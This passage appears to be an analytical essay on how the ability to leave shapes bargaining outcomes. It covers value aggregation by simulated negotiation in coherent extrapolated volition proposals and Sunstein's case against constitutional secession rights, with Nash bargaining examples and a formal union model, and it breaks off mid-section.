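# Exit threats as bargaining leverage when idealized values are aggregated by negotiation

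## Bargaining, disagreement points and extrapolated volition

Some proposals for very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would have a system act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Simulated representatives would bargain to settle the disagreements that remained. In bargaining theory, what each side would get if the talks failed helps determine what it gets if they succeed. A party with a good alternative therefore does well in the deal even if it never uses that alternative. Cass Sunstein raised a version of this problem in the constitutional debate over secession, arguing that a written right to secede invites threats to use it.

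### What people would want

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's web page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* starts with an example of missing knowledge. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds lemonade but no orange juice, and brings the lemonade, guessing that the other person would have asked for it if they had known what was there. Extrapolation also corrects for arguments a person hasn't considered and motives they haven't recognized. Someone bent on revenge might drop the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes the motive is pure goodness of heart, might reconsider after seeing how much of it was bitterness towards people who wear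 them.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a very capable AI would work out the extrapolated volitions of everyone now alive and act on them where they agree. The motive was partly political. Yudkowsky held that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and wanted a design that would give people no reason to fight over who programs the AI.

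Agreement will not settle every question, however. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want the AI not to destroy them but disagree about the best pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. This works when the AI can stand aside, but less well when standing aside also favours somebody. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that many people care about how the whole world goes, beyond their own lives, and that acting on any one such preference uses resources that others want for theirs.

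Yudkowsky also wanted the strength and clarity of preferences to count, so that a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less consensus than bringing it about. (In the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted these rules from the starting design to features that a good outcome might turn out to have.) These rules describe a fair result but leave open how to reach one. Arbital points to a procedure, Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each participant has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions that matter most to it. Each participant, or delegate, is a simulated negotiator that represents the extrapolated interests of one person or one moral theory. When delegates trade concessions, they are combining people's values by bargaining.

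Nobody is close to building CEV, and Arbital itself advises against it as a target for anyone's first advanced AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV's standard of correctness requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. But small-scale simulated bargaining already exists. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list everyone with a stake in a situation, propose ways to handle it, and work out what the parties would agree to under ideal conditions, as if all of them were present even when the story places them elsewhere.

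### What follows if the talks fail

Any such bargain needs an assumption about failure. The disagreement point is the outcome, with a payoff for each party, that a bargaining rule assumes will follow if no agreement is reached. The classic treatment is that of Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, which concerns two people who can both gain by cooperating. Call their payoffs under an agreement u1 and u2, and their payoffs without one d1 and d2. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, at least as good for each party as no agreement, that gives the largest value of

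(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

Each bracket is one party's gain over the disagreement point. If either gain is zero, the product is zero, so the rule favours agreements in which both sides gain.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a reasonable settlement ought to meet. The parties should not settle for one agreement when another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the settlement. The result also does not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction, so doubling all of one party's utility numbers leaves the chosen agreement unchanged. This is attractive when the parties are delegates for very different outlooks, because nobody has to decide how much of one person's satisfaction equals how much of another's.

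Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide, and each one's utility equals the number of units it receives. If both get nothing when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the product of their gains over that point is largest at 50 each. If the first party could instead get 40 units on its own, while the second could still get nothing, the disagreement point would be (40, 0), and the product would be largest when the first party receives 70 units and the second receives 30.

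| First party | Second party | Gains over (40, 0) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 and 50 | 500 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 and 40 | 800 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 and 30 | 900 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 and 20 | 800 |

The first party gets 70 and the second gets 30. In effect, the first party keeps the 40 it could get alone, and the two split the remaining 60 equally. The possibility of leaving moves 20 units from the second party to the first, even though nobody leaves or needs to mention leaving. Each extra unit a party could get alone raises its share of the agreement by half a unit. Only the difference between the two outside payoffs matters here, so if both parties could get 40 alone, each would again get 50.

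The outcome also depends on how much each party values additional gains. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two parties split a pie and both fallbacks are zero, but one party's utility is the square root of its share, so each further slice is worth less to it than the last. Maximizing the Nash product then gives that party a third of the pie and the other party two thirds.

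Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. Real negotiators rarely fit that description, but a designer could in principle build delegates that do. Nash's 1950 setting also includes a less noticed assumption that matters more here, that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A party that walks away therefore deprives the other only of the gains from cooperation. If a party can also do harm when talks break down, it may benefit from choosing a disagreement point as a threat.

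In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a whip, a pen, a knife and other small goods, and their disagreement point is what each already owns. In a simulated bargain, the designer has to choose the disagreement point, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes that designers usually leave each agent's fallback implicit. Arbital's instruction to leave contested matters alone arguably sets a disagreement point implicitly, because it determines what happens when people fail to agree.

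A designer could avoid bargaining altogether. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend rules that score each person's worst alternative as 0 and their best as 1, then add up the scores. The sum doesn't depend on what a person would get by leaving, unless leaving is one of the alternatives. The leverage in the 70–30 split therefore comes from the decision to combine values by negotiation, which is open to argument.

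### Threats, warnings and preferences

In the example above, suppose that the first party is offered 70 and says it will leave unless it gets 80, although leaving would bring it only 40. If the other side refused, the party would have to give up 30 units to keep its word. This is a threat in the sense of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the standard work on the subject, because the speaker announces an act that he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the moment came. Suppose instead that the other side offers only 35 and the first party says it will leave. Leaving is now in its interest, since 40 is more than 35, and Schelling proposed the word "warning" for such statements. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police if he stays is giving a warning, because he would have reason to call them, while one who promises to shoot is usually making a threat.

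*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) borrows an example from Martin Gunderson. A dancer who says he will accidentally step on his partner's foot unless she keeps time is warning her, while one who says he will do it on purpose is threatening her. Gunderson's distinction depends on whether the speaker intends the harm, which does not exactly match Schelling's test of whether the speaker would have an incentive to go through with it. Schelling's is more useful for bargaining because the listener can use it to judge whether to believe the speaker.

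A threat is credible when the party making it would find it worthwhile to carry out if refused. When the payoffs alone do not make it worthwhile, a commitment can. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by Schelling, gives the example of a union threatening a costly strike over a few cents on the wage rate. The union has no incentive to strike, either before the employer refuses or after. It does have an incentive to bind itself in advance, for example by staking its reputation, because if the employer believes the threat, the strike never happens. An exit threat, meaning a statement or policy of leaving unless given better terms, can therefore be a warning, a commitment or a bluff, even when the wording is the same.

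In the example, the first party needs only a true warning that it could leave to get 70, and the warning is so obvious to both sides that it can go unspoken. Under Nash's rule, a good alternative gives an entirely honest party the larger share, just as it does an unscrupulous one.

A genuine preference for an outcome that others hate differs from a threat to bring it about. Someone may want others to suffer, or want a world that others would find unbearable, even with no one to bargain with. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky distinguishes agents that have such aims "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic", because they can gain enormous power under some versions of the parliamentary procedure. A firm policy of never giving in to threats would discourage bluffers, who have no other reason to act, but it would give agents with these aims no reason to change what they want.

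The boundary is not always clear, because, as Robert Nozick pointed out, a person can make a threat while secretly hoping the victim resists and gives him a pretext for doing what he already wanted to do. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* answers that Schelling was describing the intention a threatener has to convey, which may be feigned. A court or a rival government still can't easily tell whether it is feigned, since it sees only what the speaker conveys, but a process that models people's minds in detail might be able to.

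### Before, during and after

Leaving means different things at different stages. The first stage is before anyone builds the AI. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations deciding whether to share one powerful system. If they cannot agree on its policy, each may build its own, possibly in an arms race that leaves less time for safety. Each side therefore has a best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and will reject any design that gives it less. Critch adds that a party may exaggerate its alternative to get more weight in the machine's decisions. Individuals can also leave at this stage. Supporters can withdraw their backing, and Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to abandon the project at any point before the final launch, but not to adjust its results to their liking.

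Once the simulated bargaining has begun, the designer's specification determines what happens if a delegate refuses to agree, and therefore how much leverage the delegate has. The delegate cannot leave the negotiation, because it has no territory or laboratory to withdraw to.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested a very small version of this. A language model played three representatives. One made a single offer, all three voted on it, and any "no" gave every group its fallback payoff. In an earlier study, GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, every one at one group's expense, while unanimity passed two, both of which benefited everyone. The power to refuse therefore protected the groups but led to very few agreements. In 60 later games with another model, telling the proposer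 how many groups gained under each plan raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31. But because there was only one offer, no representative could hold out for a better one, so the experiment provides evidence about protection but hardly any about extortion.

After the AI acts, Yudkowsky's design provides a collective exit, which he calls an escape hatch. If humanity's extrapolated volitions turn out to reject the whole arrangement, the system replaces itself with something else or shuts down. No single person can use this exit. Yudkowsky considered giving each individual a separate volition to live under from the start, but rejected the idea because he thought a collective arrangement could later turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. A dissenter might eventually get a way out if the rest of humanity's volitions favoured one, but would not have an exit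 right, which is a recognised power to leave without the others' consent.

These stages affect one another. The commenter on the Arbital page asked why a design meant to avoid conflict should not give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and these people can act to prevent this before launch. To keep them in the coalition, a designer might copy their real-world bargaining power into the simulated negotiation as its disagreement point. This would hold the coalition together by carrying today's inequalities into a procedure meant to overcome them.

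A right to leave may protect the weak, reward those who threaten to leave, or do both. The division of 100 units shows both effects. The first party can get 40 outside the agreement, so it cannot be pushed below 40, which is a safeguard if it is a vulnerable minority. The second party has the same right to leave but would get nothing by leaving, and it ends up with 30.

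## Sunstein's case against a constitutional right to secede

Constitutional lawyers face the same tension between protection and leverage when deciding whether regions should have a legal right to leave a country. Sunstein (1991) addressed this question in *Constitutionalism and Secession*, while Eastern European countries were drafting new constitutions after the collapse of communist rule. The Soviet Constitution guaranteed a right to secede, but Sunstein preferred the American design, which had no such right. He argued that a right to secede would discourage compromise, raise the stakes of everyday decisions and "create dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation".

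Three years later, Chen and Ordeshook (1994) quoted this passage as the conventional wisdom. Leventoglu and colleagues set out to challenge this dominant view with a formal model. Even Law & Liberty's *The Case for Exit Rights Federalism*, which favours exit clauses, accepts that most scholars of federalism oppose them.

### What counts as a right to secede

Sunstein is writing about a legal right to secede, one that a constitution states or that judges can find implied in it, and that a court would enforce. This differs from a moral claim to independence and from a revolution. Some secessionists in the American South claimed that the Constitution implied such a right. More of them appealed to a right outside the text, which they located in the Declaration of Independence and which no court could have enforced.

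In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that American states have a constitutional right to secede, calling the country "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". Sunstein thought no serious scholar still defended that claim. Levinson's *Secession, Marriage, and Counseling* (2023) disputes that the American question is settled, but separates it from the general problems that secession raises anywhere. Sunstein's main argument addresses the general question of what any constitution ought to contain.

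The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes an explicit right to secede from secession by constitutional amendment, and points out in a note that Sunstein does not draw this distinction. It matters for leverage because an amendment normally needs the agreement of people outside the region. A region that can leave only by amendment has no exit right in the strict sense, so its threats to leave carry less weight. Sunstein's objections are most convincing against a right that a region can exercise on its own.

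### Giving up the option together

Sunstein regards constitutions partly as precommitment, in which people give up an option in advance because keeping it would lead to worse results. He takes two clauses of the American Constitution as models. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states. Without it, each state could gain by taxing its neighbours' goods, the neighbours would retaliate, and all would end up poorer. The Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to honour the court judgments of the others. A state might want to ignore a judgment against one of its residents, but its residents also need other states to honour the judgments they win.

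He thinks secession has the same structure, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma. Each party does better by keeping an option, whatever the others do, yet all of them do worse when everyone keeps it than when no one does. The table shows invented payoffs for two equally strong regions, with region A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B gives up the right to leave | B keeps the right |
|---|---|---|
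| A gives up the right to leave | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A keeps the right | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B gives up its right to secede, A gets 3 by giving up its own and 4 by keeping it, because A can then threaten to secede and B cannot. If B keeps its right, A gets 1 by giving up its own and 2 by keeping it. A therefore keeps its right whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. A constitution that binds both at the same moment gives each of them 3. Sunstein sees a constitution without a secession right as a mutual waiver of this kind.

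The reasoning is valid for payoffs like these, but regions of unequal strength may not face such payoffs. In the earlier division of 100 units, the party that could get 40 alone received 70. If both parties gave up the power to leave, and each got nothing without a deal, that party would receive 50. It would lose 20 units from the mutual waiver, so it does not face the dilemma.

The strong party would gain from the waiver only if bargaining under threat were very wasteful. Suppose that quarrels about leaving reduce the total from 100 to T. The strong party then gets 40 plus half of the remaining T − 40. This is less than the 50 it would get under the waiver only if T is below 60, meaning the quarrels destroy more than 40% of what the two could produce together.

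Sunstein's case is stronger if neither region knows at the founding which of them will later have the good alternative. Each then faces an even chance of 70 or 30, which averages 50, the same as under the waiver. Any waste, or any dislike of risk, makes the waiver better for both. The argument therefore works best for a constitution that the regions adopt early, before an event such as an oil discovery shows which of them has the good alternative.

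### Threats in everyday politics

Where the law gives no right to secede, a regional leader who talks of leaving may be talking about breaking the law and perhaps fighting a war. Sunstein argues that a legal right makes the threat plausible at any time. In his example, a legislature ought to decide on a tobacco tax by considering health, revenue and fairness, but a tobacco-growing region with a right to leave could turn the debate into one about its continued membership. It could also demand benefits unrelated to tobacco or to any reason it might have for wanting independence.

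Sunstein concedes that the threat has to be credible, which limits the danger considerably. Suppose the region gets 60 from the union and could get 40 alone. A tobacco tax that costs it 5 still leaves it with 55, so a threat to leave over the tax would not be credible. If it gets only 43 from the union, the same tax leaves it with 38, and it would do better alone. Any benefit worth more than 2, such as a tax exemption or a new railway, would then keep it in.

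Leverage on unrelated matters therefore follows logically from a right to leave, at least for a region that is nearly indifferent about staying. How many regions are in that position is an empirical question. (Nash's rule would give the region credit for its 40 in both cases, but a vote on one tax is rarely a fresh division of everything the union produces.)

Sunstein also expects regions to hold out for better terms when they would otherwise have compromised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this part of the argument to Albert Hirschman, the economist who in 1970 contrasted leaving an organization with staying to complain and improve it. Members who can leave easily have less reason to work at persuading others, and a minority can use the threat of leaving as a veto over the majority. Sunstein wants constitutions to encourage principled argument and minimize strategic bargaining.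 But a government may also listen more carefully to people who can leave, which would make their complaints more effective. Hirschman's distinction alone does not show which effect is larger.

Sunstein draws on Abraham Lincoln's first inaugural address of 1861 to explain the threat to majority rule. Lincoln called the central idea of secession "the essence of anarchy". He argued that if a minority will secede whenever it cannot accept a decision, either the majority gives way or government stops. He added that a minority that secedes sets a precedent its own minorities can use against it.

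The point about precedent is the weaker of the two, because most small groups could not run a state. The philosopher Christopher Wellman, who defends a broad moral right to secede, grants it only where a local majority votes to leave and both the new state and the remaining one could function. Under that rule, the splitting would soon stop. Lincoln's point about the majority giving way still holds, because a single region that can credibly threaten to leave has a veto.

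Sunstein also expects a written right to secede to inflame ethnic and factional feeling. *A More Orderly Disunion* (2020), a review of Waters's defence of secession, describes how this might happen. Once the law recognizes a right, a culture grows up around it and more people are willing to use it. This is a guess about psychology, and some theorists guess the opposite. Revista IDEES's *Proceduralizing territorial conflicts in the name of constitutionalism* presents the view that treating secession as a taboo can strengthen secessionist movements. People who resent having no choice about membership lose that grievance once they have a choice.

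The claim about planning has a firmer basis. A government has less reason to build a power station in a region that may soon leave and take it along, and a region has less reason to accept sacrifices now for later benefits. Gradstein argues in *Political Bargaining in a Federation* that an option to secede may lead regions to distort their political choices to strengthen their bargaining positions. The federation could then become inefficient, and unattractive to the minority the option was supposed to protect. This damage can occur without anyone making a threat, since a region may change its policies just to look readier to leave.

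### Marriage and the stronger spouse

Sunstein compares secession to divorce. When divorce is difficult, spouses have a reason to adapt to each other and to work on a marriage they might neglect if either could leave at any time. Regions that cannot easily leave a country may have a similar reason to cooperate. He concedes, however, that restricting divorce can give the stronger spouse more power.

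This concession hurts his case more than he seems to allow. If nobody can leave, parties that fail to agree stay together on whatever terms the stronger one can impose. Suppose a region could get 40 on its own, but the national majority can outvote it and leave it with 20. A right to leave would let the region refuse anything below 40, but without one it has to accept 20. The mutual waiver looked fair in the earlier calculation because both parties fell back to zero, and a region facing a hostile majority can't count on that.

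Wellman uses divorce to support the opposite conclusion. He observes that rich people often divorce poorer spouses, and that the inequality affects the terms of the divorce without ruling it out. A rich region could likewise secede and continue to support the poorer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that courts can make a former spouse pay, but no effective international body can make a newly independent country keep sending money to its former partner. This is a good reason to worry about rich regions that want to escape their obligations, but not a reason to keep a poor region inside a country that mistreats it.

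### Emigration and loose confederations

Many people who reject a right to secede support a right to emigrate, and Sunstein defends treating the two differently because they carry different strategic risks. One person's departure rarely harms a country much, so threatening to emigrate gives that person almost no influence over national policy. A seceding region takes land and taxpayers with it, and its government can bargain on behalf of all its residents. A regional vote to leave also binds residents who wanted to stay, while an emigrant normally decides for one person or household.

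Emigration can still put pressure on governments. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, argues that citizens who can leave a legal order may push states to change their laws, sometimes more effectively than deliberation does. This pressure usually comes from many separate decisions to leave, and nobody can offer to call them all off in return for a concession. A large employer that threatens to move its factories abroad can make such an offer, even though it is a private party. How much damage a departure would do, and whether the party leaving can bargain over it, therefore matter more than whether that party is an individual or a group.

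Sunstein also allows that a loose confederation may be different. If its members have kept most of their powers and share little beyond a market or a defence pact, a departure disrupts less, and the members may never have agreed to be governed by a common majority. Bauböck (2019) makes a similar distinction in *A multilevel theory of democratic secession*. He accepts a unilateral right to leave only for member states of a union, which must still negotiate fair terms of separation.

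### Protection without a right to leave

One objection to Sunstein is that governments will treat regions better if the regions can leave. Regions do risk abuse by their governments, and Sunstein accepts that secession is sometimes morally justified. But he denies that a moral justification is enough to support a constitutional right. An oppressed region could use a general right to secede, but so could the tobacco growers, and he thinks other arrangements can protect regions with less risk.

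Under federalism, a region can control its own schools or language policy. Checks and balances make it harder for one faction to take over the whole government. Entrenched rights put some matters beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, and judicial review lets courts enforce those rights. If these fail, the parties can negotiate a separation, as Norway and Sweden did in 1905. As a last resort, an oppressed people can revolt.

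These protections work well for a minority that loses some votes and wins others. They are less reassuring for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a permanent minority, a group with good reason to expect that the political process will keep going against its most basic values. The courts such a group relies on belong to the same state, and negotiated separation requires the consent of a government that may benefit from refusing. Revolution is so dangerous that nobody would start one over a tobacco tax, as Sunstein wants, but the danger also deters weak groups with serious grievances. A well-armed region with a minor complaint may be able to make a more credible threat than a defenceless region that suffers terrible abuse.

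Another reply is that the constitutional text makes little difference, because a determined region will try to leave whatever the law provides, and a determined government will try to stop it. If so, a written right would do neither the harm that Sunstein fears nor the good that its supporters expect. His definition of the right suggests an answer. If courts enforce the right, the government loses its legal grounds for resisting, which makes leaving easier and the threat more credible. This assumes that the government would obey a court order to give up part of the country.

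### Qualified rights and Buchanan's reply

A constitution could permit secession but make it difficult. The philosopher Allen Buchanan compares such a right to the power to amend the American Constitution, which requires one supermajority in Congress and another among the states. Well-chosen hurdles, such as supermajorities and waiting periods, might reduce opportunistic threats to a tolerable level while still allowing secession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this reply but wrongly reports that Sunstein failed to consider it. Part III of Sunstein's article discusses qualified rights, though they do not change his general recommendation to leave secession out of constitutions.

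Buchanan's analogy has a weakness, because amending the Constitution requires winning over people with different interests across the country, while a supermajority within one region requires no persuasion outside it. The supermajority requirement does prevent regional politicians from threatening to leave when most of their voters would rather stay. A waiting period lets tempers cool, but it also prolongs the uncertainty that makes long-term planning difficult.

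Such hurdles also reduce the protection the right was meant to give. Suppose that, in the division of 100 units, they mean the first party could get only 20 by leaving, instead of 40. Its share under Nash's rule falls from 70 to 60, as Sunstein would want, but the least it can be sure of getting also falls, from 40 to 20. The hurdles make leaving harder for every region, whether it is oppressed or opportunistic.

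Restricting the grounds for secession is more selective. In his general theory of secession, Buchanan recognizes a unilateral moral right to leave mainly as a remedy for grave injustices, such as large-scale violations of human rights, unjust annexation, or a state's persistent violation of agreements on regional self-government. If a constitution adopted the same list, a region could not secede over a tobacco tax, and a government could keep its regions by treating them justly. But an impartial judge would be hard to find. A national court would have to rule that its own government had committed a grave injustice, while regional leaders would have a strong incentive to describe a tax dispute as persecution.

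Other theorists think procedural hurdles would be enough. Weinstock (2001), in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede*, argues that they can make secession too difficult for regions to threaten it effectively in everyday politics. Shorten (2014), in *Constitutional Secession Rights, Exit Threats and Multinational Democracy*, concludes that opponents have overstated the case against secession rights. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Veil, the Scales and the Sword* recommends that courts and legislatures impose reasonable requirements that make secession difficult but not impossible, and treats the Canadian Supreme Court's approach to Quebec as a model.

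Defenders of secession can also object that the word "blackmail" implies that the existing division of benefits is fair. If a region has paid more than its share for decades, threatening to leave may get it only what it should have had already. Sunstein could answer that the size of a concession depends on how credible the threat is, whatever the merits of the complaint. That is true, but bargaining power does not track merit very closely in the ordinary politics he wants to protect either.

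Buchanan shares some of Sunstein's worries. He fears that an easy right to secede would let regions extort concessions and make governments reluctant to grant regional autonomy, since a region with its own parliament is already partly equipped for independence. A government might give a region more autonomy to persuade it to stay, or withhold autonomy so that it doesn't become able to leave, and theory alone cannot show which response would be more common.

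Sunstein also identifies a benefit of an exit right that the prisoners' dilemma leaves out, because its payoff table assumes that both regions are already in the union. Independent territories that are unsure how a new union will work may refuse to join unless they can leave if it goes badly. Without an exit right, there may be no union at all, and his comparison of unions with and without the right does not cover that case.

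Sunstein would leave a right to secede out of the constitution, which is milder than prohibiting secession. Some democracies ban secessionist parties or make their territorial unity unamendable. Sunstein's argument supports neither measure, but a constitution that doesn't mention secession also carries risks. Ginsburg (2019) found that ambiguous constitutions allow secessionist movements to gather support and lead to more violence, without making the movements more likely to succeed, and advised drafters to address secession directly.

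## A model in which a right to leave lets a union form

Sunstein conceded that territories might refuse to join a union they could not leave. Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) modeled that case in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*. Two states would be richer in a union, but the politically weaker one stays out because it expects the stronger one to take nearly all the gains. The weaker state may join if it can leave easily, because the stronger state then has to keep it content.

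### Why words on paper might matter

The model extends one by Chen and Ordeshook (1994), who asked in *Constitutional Secession Clauses* why a secession clause, a mere "parchment barrier", would change anyone's behavior. Their federation has three units that produce more together than apart and divide the product in fixed shares. The first unit can try to secede, and the other two then decide separately whether to punish it. If both do, the first unit stays in with a smaller share for that period, and punishing lowers the payoff of each of the other two. If either doesn't, the federation dissolves.

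Suppose the first unit gets 8 a period inside the federation, could get 10 alone, and would get 5 in any period when the others punished it. It stays if it expects punishment and leaves if it doesn't. Either expectation can prove correct, because each of the other two units would punish only if it expected the other to join in and would lose little enough by doing so. Neither would punish alone, since one punisher cannot stop a secession. A constitutional clause that allows or forbids secession can settle whether everyone expects punishment. A unit that got 12 inside would stay under either clause, so the wording matters only when a unit would do better alone.

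Because the shares are fixed, a right to leave cannot change how this federation divides its product. Chen and Ordeshook also admitted they could not explain why a unit facing a permanent disadvantage would have joined, and they suggested letting the units bargain over shares. Leventoglu and colleagues let whichever state is in power propose a new division each period, and they add a founding stage in which the states choose whether to unite. They also reduce the number of units to two and drop the punishment, so they assume the union will honour the right.

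### The setup

At the founding, two states can stay independent or form a union, with or without an exit right. If they cannot agree, they stay independent. Alone, State 1 produces π1 units of a good each period and State 2 produces π2. Together they produce K(π1 + π2), where K is greater than 1 and measures how productive the union is.

In each period, one state is the majority, which controls federal policy and proposes how to divide the joint product. State 1 is the majority with probability p ≥ 1/2, and State 2 with probability 1 − p. The minority can refuse the proposal, which causes deadlock for that period and leaves each state with its own output minus a deadlock cost c. The minority represents a region that has little say in the capital but can obstruct federal policy at home.

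If the constitution includes an exit right, the minority can also leave. If it does, each state pays a one-time secession cost s and keeps its own output from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit received next period.

An agreement produces more than a deadlock does, and the difference is the surplus:

T = (K − 1)(π1 + π2) + 2c.

The first term is the extra output from uniting, and the second is the two deadlock costs that an agreement avoids. For example, with π1 = π2 = 10, K = 1.5, c = 4, s = 2 and δ = 0.9, the union produces 30 a period. In a deadlock each state has 6, or 12 in all, so T is 18.

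### Why the weaker state refuses

Without an exit right, the majority has to offer only what the minority would get from deadlock. That is 6, and the majority keeps 24. Averaged over good and bad periods, State 2 expects

(1 − p)T + (π2 − c).

If the states are equally likely to hold power, each expects 15 a period. If p is 0.8, State 2 expects 0.2 × 18 + 6 = 9.6. It earns 10 alone, so it refuses to join. State 1 then gets 10 instead of the 20.4 it would have expected in the union.

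Both states would prefer a union that gave each of them 15. State 1 could promise this split at the founding, but whenever it held power it could offer State 2 only 6, and State 2 would gain nothing by refusing. State 2 foresees this and ignores the promise. State 1 loses a profitable union because it cannot bind itself to keep the promise.

In *Secessionism and Minority Protection in an Uncertain World*, Anesi (2010) finds a similar problem in Norway's departure from Sweden. After a decade of failed talks, the two countries' leaders signed a general agreement in 1903. The Swedish government broke its commitments in 1904, and Norway left the following year.

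### What the right changes

Suppose both states now have the right to leave, State 2 is in the minority, and p is still 0.8. At this discount factor, an income of 10 in every period is worth 100 today, so leaving is worth 98 after the secession cost. If State 1 kept offering 6, staying would be worth 6 now plus 0.9 × 96 from the future, or 92.4, so State 2 would leave.

To keep it, State 1 has to raise the offer until staying is also worth 98. The offer that does this is

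x = [π2 − (1 − δ)s − δ(1 − p)(T + π2 − c)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)].

The first two terms in the numerator together give State 2's income from leaving, less the secession cost spread over time, which comes to 9.8. The third term subtracts what State 2 expects from its own future turns in power. The denominator accounts for State 2 receiving the same offer whenever it is in the minority again. With these numbers, x is 5.48 / 0.82, or about 6.68. The extra 0.68 is enough to close a gap of 5.6 because State 2 can expect it in four periods out of five, and the later payments are worth about 4.9 today.

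State 2 now expects 0.8 × 6.68 + 0.2 × 24, or about 10.15 a period, which is more than 10, so it joins. Granting the right raises what State 1 expects from the 10 it earns alone to about 19.85. State 1 would have preferred the union that gave it 20.4, but State 2 would never have joined that union.

Neither state ever leaves this union. State 1 knows exactly what leaving is worth to State 2 and can always match it, because the two produce more together than apart. Yet the possibility of exit affects every division State 1 proposes. If the states repealed the exit clause, State 1's next offer would be 6. Because the clause is never used, an observer might wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

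### Where the right stops working

The results depend heavily on how dominant State 1 is. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes only p.

| Chance that State 1 is the majority | State 2 expects, without the right | Offer to State 2, with the right | State 2 expects, with the right | Does State 2 join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.40 | 6.00 | 11.40 | Yes, either way |
| 0.77 | 10.14 | 6.09 | 10.21 | Yes, either way |
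| 0.80 | 9.60 | 6.68 | 10.15 | Only with the right |
| 0.85 | 8.70 | 7.58 | 10.05 | Only with the right |
| 0.90 | 7.80 | 8.40 | 9.96 | No |

When p is below about 0.765, the threat to leave is not credible, because State 2 holds power often enough that it would accept 6 in a bad period to get 24 in a good one. State 1 knows this and offers 6, just as it would if there were no right to leave.

Between 0.765 and 0.778, the right to leave improves State 2's terms in a union it would have joined anyway. This is the closest the model comes to the leverage that worried Sunstein, and in this example it is worth at most about 0.2 a period. From 0.778 to 0.875, a union forms only if there is a right to leave.

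When p is above 0.875, State 2 refuses to join even with a right to leave. Leaving would cost it 2, so once it has joined, State 1 can keep its payoff slightly below what it would earn alone, and State 2 is in power too rarely to make up the difference. If leaving were free, State 2 would join however dominant State 1 was, but if leaving cost more than 3.5, it would refuse even at p = 0.8.

This complicates the case for qualified secession rights, because supermajorities and waiting periods raise s. A clause with too many hurdles may fail to reassure the states it was meant to attract. Leventoglu and colleagues think a clause should lower s by replacing a chaotic break-up with an orderly procedure.

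The more productive the union, the higher p must be before State 2's threat to leave is credible. If uniting doubled output (K = 2), State 2 would have so much to lose that its threat would become credible only at a p of about 0.85. If uniting raised output by only a fifth, the threat would be credible from about 0.65. An exit right therefore constrains the majority most easily in unions that are not very valuable.

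### Why the weak state gains

State 1 has the same right to leave as State 2 but gains nothing from it. When State 1 is in the minority, it also receives an offer of 6, but it expects to be back in power four times out of five. It would give that up by leaving, so it cannot credibly threaten to leave.

This gain comes from political weakness, not poverty. Suppose State 1 could produce 15 alone and State 2 only 5. Total output would be unchanged, T would still be 18, and at p = 0.8 the right to leave would raise State 2's offer by the same 0.68. In the earlier division of 100 units, by contrast, the party with the better outside alternative took 20 units from the party with none.

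The contrast depends on who makes the offers. Here the majority makes one proposal each period and the minority can only respond, so the majority offers just enough to stop it leaving. Of the 10 extra units that the union produces, State 2 gets about 0.15 and State 1 gets 9.85. Nash's rule, with independence as the disagreement point, would give each of them 5. In this model the exit right sets a floor under State 2's payoff, so it protects State 2 only when the majority would otherwise push it below that floor.

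The right to leave therefore prevents State 1 from making State 2 much worse off than if it had never joined, but any promise State 1 made at the founding to split the gains equally would still be unenforceable.

### Can the weaker state ask for more?

State 2 could announce that it will leave unless it gets 9. In the model, State 1 would ignore this and offer 6.68, because State 2 would be no better off leaving than accepting.

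Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, had already made this point against Sunstein. Huysmans's union has a core with a legislative majority and a periphery with different interests. The core can pass laws that benefit itself and harm the periphery. Unlike State 2, the periphery can always secede illegally, though doing so does it some harm.

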